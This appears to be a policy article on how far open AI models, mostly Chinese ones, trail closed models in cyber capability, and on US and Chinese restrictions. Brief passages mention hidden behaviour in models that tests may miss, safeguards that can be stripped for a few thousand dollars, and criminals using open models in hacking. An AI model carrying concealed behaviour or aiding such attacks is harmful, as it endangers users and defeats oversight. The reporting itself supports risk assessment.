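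Even six months may understate the gap. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers concentrate on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's four months to nearly eight. But the post also warns that private tests can make the gap look too large, because testers often run open models through outside hosts to keep their questions private, and a host may serve a model badly.

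Other estimates vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, on which GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. Lambert estimates a gap of 6 to 18 months. In March, before GLM-5.2 came out, he wrote that he expected the gap to grow, because developers now get much of their improvement from complex practice environments, which are harder to copy than a model's answers.

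AISI tested cybersecurity separately, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The tasks ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. In 2025 AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

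AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own, using the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had sometimes completed. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than an older Claude model. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and a model that gets stuck might lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

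The models' safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI asked again. Kimi K3 did not refuse when AISI and its American counterpart later tested it on developing attacks. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results how soon open models would match the large advance in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Open models may have caught up in only about five months. The House committees cite an unnamed American developer, which found in September that Zhipu's newest open model, probably GLM-5.3, released in August, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. American developers have an interest in making Chinese models look dangerous, but the US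 government's standards institute also rated Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open model so far.

### What a few months are worth

If open models follow within four to seven months, restricting a closed model can only delay attackers who are willing to wait, but that delay can still prevent harm if defenders use it. Suppose a security team needs 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, the software's maker needs 60 days to write and test a fix, and customers take 30 days to install it, for a total of four months. With a four-month lag, any slip in this schedule leaves some customers exposed when an open model arrives, while a seven-month lag leaves three months to spare.

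The delay helps much less where repairs are slow. Most of the flaws Project Glasswing found were still unrepaired in October, after a comparable open model had apparently come out. Hospitals may also depend on old equipment that nobody can patch in seven months. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore consider how quickly the people it is protecting can act, as well as how soon rivals will catch up.

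A short lag also reduces what small firms lose from a restriction. A firm that cannot get Mythos may be able to search its own code for vulnerabilities with a similar open model before the end of the year. But the firm would start at the same time as attackers, which early access was supposed to prevent.

### Did the June order drive customers away?

The AFP story connects the growing interest in open models with US government action. Besides the order against Anthropic, it reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new model, GPT-5.6. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June.

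The order cannot explain most of that fall, because it took effect about nine-tenths of the way through the period and left most of Anthropic's models available. The three companies must have been losing share for other reasons, and price is the obvious one.

OpenRouter is also an unusual part of the market. Its customers want to switch between models, whereas a bank with an annual contract for Claude sends its requests straight to Anthropic or a cloud company. OpenRouter's rankings count tokens rather than spending, which gives cheap models more weight. If a start-up spends $3,000 on a closed model and $100 on an open one that costs a thirtieth as much per token, the open model accounts for half of the start-up's tokens but only about 3% of its spending.

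The figures could also be too low. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens American customers requested through OpenRouter in August went to open models, most of them Chinese. The House committees warn that data from such services could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it excludes companies that run the models on their own machines.

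Interviews provide some evidence that the order affected people's plans. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music start-up, told AFP that losing Fable was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said that relying on one frontier model makes a product less dependable. In India, a partner at the law firm Trilegal told Business Standard that access to models was now a supply-chain risk. He advised companies to use suppliers from several regions, run some open models themselves and write contracts that allow for political disruption.

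Larger companies gave different reasons. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, told the House committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Chinese models also stayed popular after Fable returned in July. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The order probably strengthened an existing trend, particularly among small firms that couldn't negotiate guaranteed access. Neither AFP nor the House committees give weekly figures for the same customers before and after 12 June, which would show how much difference the order made.

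### The reasons for restricting Chinese models

The two House committees made the most detailed case for restrictions in a report published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei. Small rural phone companies kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, even after Congress had received warnings about it. Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing it. The chairmen fear that American firms will come to depend on Chinese models in the same way, then face higher prices or lose access to new versions.

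This comparison is only partly right, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer goes bankrupt or Beijing stops exporting newer models. But customers also need improvements, and the chairmen note that replacing a model built into other software can take months. Depending on an American supplier has similar risks, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

A second concern is that a model might contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Running it on private servers prevents the developer from seeing the customer's data, but does not remove anything harmful that the model learned in training. Uren finds this part of the report vague and thinks the concern applies to any AI system. DoorDash treats the models' answers and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has tampered with the files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. A start-up with three programmers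 would find this harder, so published test results from a government institute could help it more than a general warning.

The evidence that criminals use open models is stronger than it was in 2025. The chairmen describe an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to The Business Times' *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Neither account establishes what the attackers could have done with other tools.

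These attacks are a good reason to be cautious about publishing such models, but not to stop American companies from using them, because a hacker in another country would still have a copy if Airbnb deleted its own. The House committees estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, which many criminals could afford.

American officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged in April that they were stealing American labs' work on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. If so, penalizing those developers would be better targeted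 than barring every firm from using their models, although a ban would also reduce what they earn from copying.

Anthropic has tried to solve this problem itself. In October it reported that, with new defences, distillers could extract 90% to 99% less of its models' reasoning. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic estimates that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless cases. If that rate applies to individual requests, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day could flag up to 10,000 of them. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for immediate government action.

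The Chinese Embassy in Washington opposed restrictions, saying they turn trade and technology into political issues. In *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, the industry expert Xiang Ligang predicted that political pressure would override companies' commercial judgement. Both the embassy and Xiang want to protect Chinese exporters. Uren's criticism is more useful to American policymakers. He argues that obstructing Chinese models will not stop companies from using them unless the United States also produces a good, cheap open model of its own. The House committees also recommend producing one.

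### What Washington had decided

American companies could still download and use Chinese open models at the end of November. The restrictions in force were much narrower than those that had been proposed.

| Measure | Who would be affected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Chinese developers and possibly their American customers | The Commerce Department studied it in 2025 but had not acted by mid-October |
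| Removing DeepSeek products | Federal civilian agencies | The Department of Homeland Security ordered it in October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Two members of the House introduced it on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Officials were discussing it in November |
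| Ban in government systems, contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | The House committees recommended it on 20 November |

Adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List might not do much to restrict their models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes a listing as a way to block American access unless the government grants a licence, but Zhipu was already on the list and its models were still available on Amazon's cloud service. According to the article, officials preferred procurement limits and security warnings to an outright ban.

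The Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb post on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. A firm that knows what its software contains could comply at little cost. But a small firm that buys a customer-service tool may not know that a Chinese model runs inside it, so it would make more sense to require disclosure from the tool's maker.

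Procurement bans could also affect private developers. The FIREWALL Act would stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, even if an American company made the software. Section 1651 also covers models made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling restricted ones. Suppose a five-person company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen to read engineering drawings and sells the result to a shipyard and a naval base. It would have to give up the naval base as a customer or rebuild the product on another model. Distilling its own model into a smaller one would not help, because the smaller model would also count as a derivative.

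A large contractor could keep two versions of its product, one for the government and one for everyone else. Small suppliers would be more likely to drop Chinese models altogether, so the bans could discourage commercial use that they don't prohibit. The House committees' recommendation at least covers only sensitive functions in private infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A power company could still use Qwen to sort job applications but not to control its grid.

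VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the Commerce Department also tightened its limits on rented chips in November. That could slow development of future Chinese models, but it doesn't affect copies of models that people already have.

### China's draft export rules

In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials, too, had discussed export limits on future models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos. The officials had not made a decision.

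A draft that China published on 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, prohibiting the export of 6 and requiring a licence for 17. A model's weights could need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the best in the world, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The computing threshold is the same as California's, and Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold.

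The draft has separate rules for models trained on sensitive Chinese data. A developer could not export a model trained on "core data", and would generally need a licence for one trained on "important data", a broader category. Selling weights abroad could therefore break the rules even if the data never left China. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists some tools for generating malicious code as prohibited and some tools for finding software flaws as needing a licence.

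The planned Chinese rules have large exceptions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that they would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, and that exporters of other open-source AI could get streamlined treatment such as automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps, websites and online services. The American order of June, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights they had never been able to get.

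China had not imposed general limits on foreign access by late November. Companies could comment on the draft rules until 15 November, and the only part in force was a duty to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for model weights. The final rules' effect on small foreign developers will depend on whether the automatic licences are granted automatically in practice.

Some Chinese companies had already become more cautious. The Business Times reports that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and Zhipu warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments suggest that leaving hacking material out of training makes an open model harder to misuse. However, the founder of an AI safety company quoted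 in the article cautioned that no current method removes the risk completely.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had anticipated this in the summer, when he told AFP that if Mythos-level models are risky, China will not want them to be open either. A small developer planning to rely on Chinese models can therefore expect to keep the ones it has, but the next generation may not be free to download.

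### Open models from other countries

Meta supplied many of the world's open models until 2025 but has since become less committed to openness. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, though it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August. According to AFP, the main Western developer that still champions open release is the French company Mistral, whose models include Mistral Large 4.

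Lambert explains that there are so few because competing near the frontier costs billions of dollars, and most companies have no clear way to earn that back from a model they give away. Nvidia is an exception because it sells processors, which people need to run open models. It publishes its own Nemotron models and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, which released Beam in October. In 2026 it also agreed to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia's money could give small firms an American alternative to Qwen and Kimi, but one company would then sell the processors, fund some of the models and own a major site for distributing them.

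Lambert thinks small developers would gain more from cheap models that do one or two jobs well than from another attempt to match frontier models. A company might use a closed model to plan a complicated task and a small open one to do the repetitive parts. He estimates that the small model can be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. Few companies build such models, even though they need much less computing power and carry less risk of misuse.

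Governments can also fund their own models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus in 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, and published its training data and code as well as its weights. Apertus is much less capable than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it would be a poor substitute for them in finding software flaws or doing difficult programming. But a country that wants to translate public notices or sort letters to a ministry may care more about being able to inspect the model and never losing access to it. Switzerland could train Apertus because it already had a supercomputer, but a country without one could adapt the finished model to its own languages for far less than training a new one would cost.
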